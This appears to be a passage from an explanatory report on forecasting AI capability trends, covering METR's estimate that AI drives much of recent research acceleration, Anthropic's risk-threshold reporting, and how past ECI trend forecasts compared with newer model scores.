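A forecast needs to distinguish a jump, which raises all later scores by the same amount, from a faster slope, which adds more each year. If the old pace was 15 points a year, a slope 1.63 times as steep gives about 24 points a year, so a forecast that assumes 29 would be about 10 points too high after two years.

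#### What caused the acceleration

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Nostalgebraist suggests a different cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which could have sped up OpenAI first and Anthropic a year later. OpenAI's pace rose in 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to be a plausible explanation. The theory accounts for both accelerations with a single cause, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic would have lagged by a year.

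The slope alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right. That would take evidence about the research itself, such as which improvements raised the scores and whether staff could have made them as quickly without AI. METR saw some evidence of this kind, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, so the estimate of 80% carries much less weight than the measured rise in pace.

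#### A threshold of exactly two

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. METR used that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

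The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to measure when reasonable analyses of the AECI range from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. A company that acts only when its best estimate passes 2 will often act late, so a rule based on the upper end of the interval would be safer.

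### How past forecasts have done

In late 2025, Ho and colleagues extended their trend of 0.55 raw units a year and forecast a capability of about 4.4, or an ECI of about 192, by October 2028. The same trend implied an ECI of about 166 for 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 174.

| Trend extended to 9 November 2026 | Points a year | Forecast | Shortfall against 174 |
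|---|---|---|---|
| Best models without reasoning, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 146 | 28 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2023 to autumn 2025 | 13.1 | 166 | 8 |
| Best reasoning models, September 2024 to June 2026 | 14.2 | 168 | 6 |

All three forecasts were too low. The first missed by more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, because it assumed the pace before reasoning models would continue. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend as it stood in September 2024 also underestimated the following year's progress, but only slightly.

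Adding back models from before 2023 made Ho and colleagues' forecast worse. The resulting trend was slower and reached only about 3.8 raw units by October 2028, or roughly 178 on the ECI. Fable 5.2 came within about 4 points of that score almost two years before that date.

The two later forecasts were more accurate than the table suggests. The best score is most likely to be above its trend when a new record is set, because it then stays flat until the next record. The latest trend would have been only a point below GPT-6 Astra's score of 169. Epoch AI also changed its method in the meantime, which may have raised the newest scores by a few points.

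Epoch AI's September data include a 90% prediction interval for the next record model. For 9 November, the interval ran from about 164 to 174, and Fable 5.2 is at the very top of that range. The interval allows for errors in the scores and scatter around the line, but it assumes that the line stays straight. If the trend changed again as it did in 2024, the best models would soon fall outside the interval.

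The forecast from 2025 puts the best score at 192 in October 2028. The best score is now 174, from Fable 5.2, so it needs to rise by only about 9 points a year to match the forecast. At the recent pace of 14 points a year it would reach about 201, so the forecast will prove too low unless progress slows by about a third.
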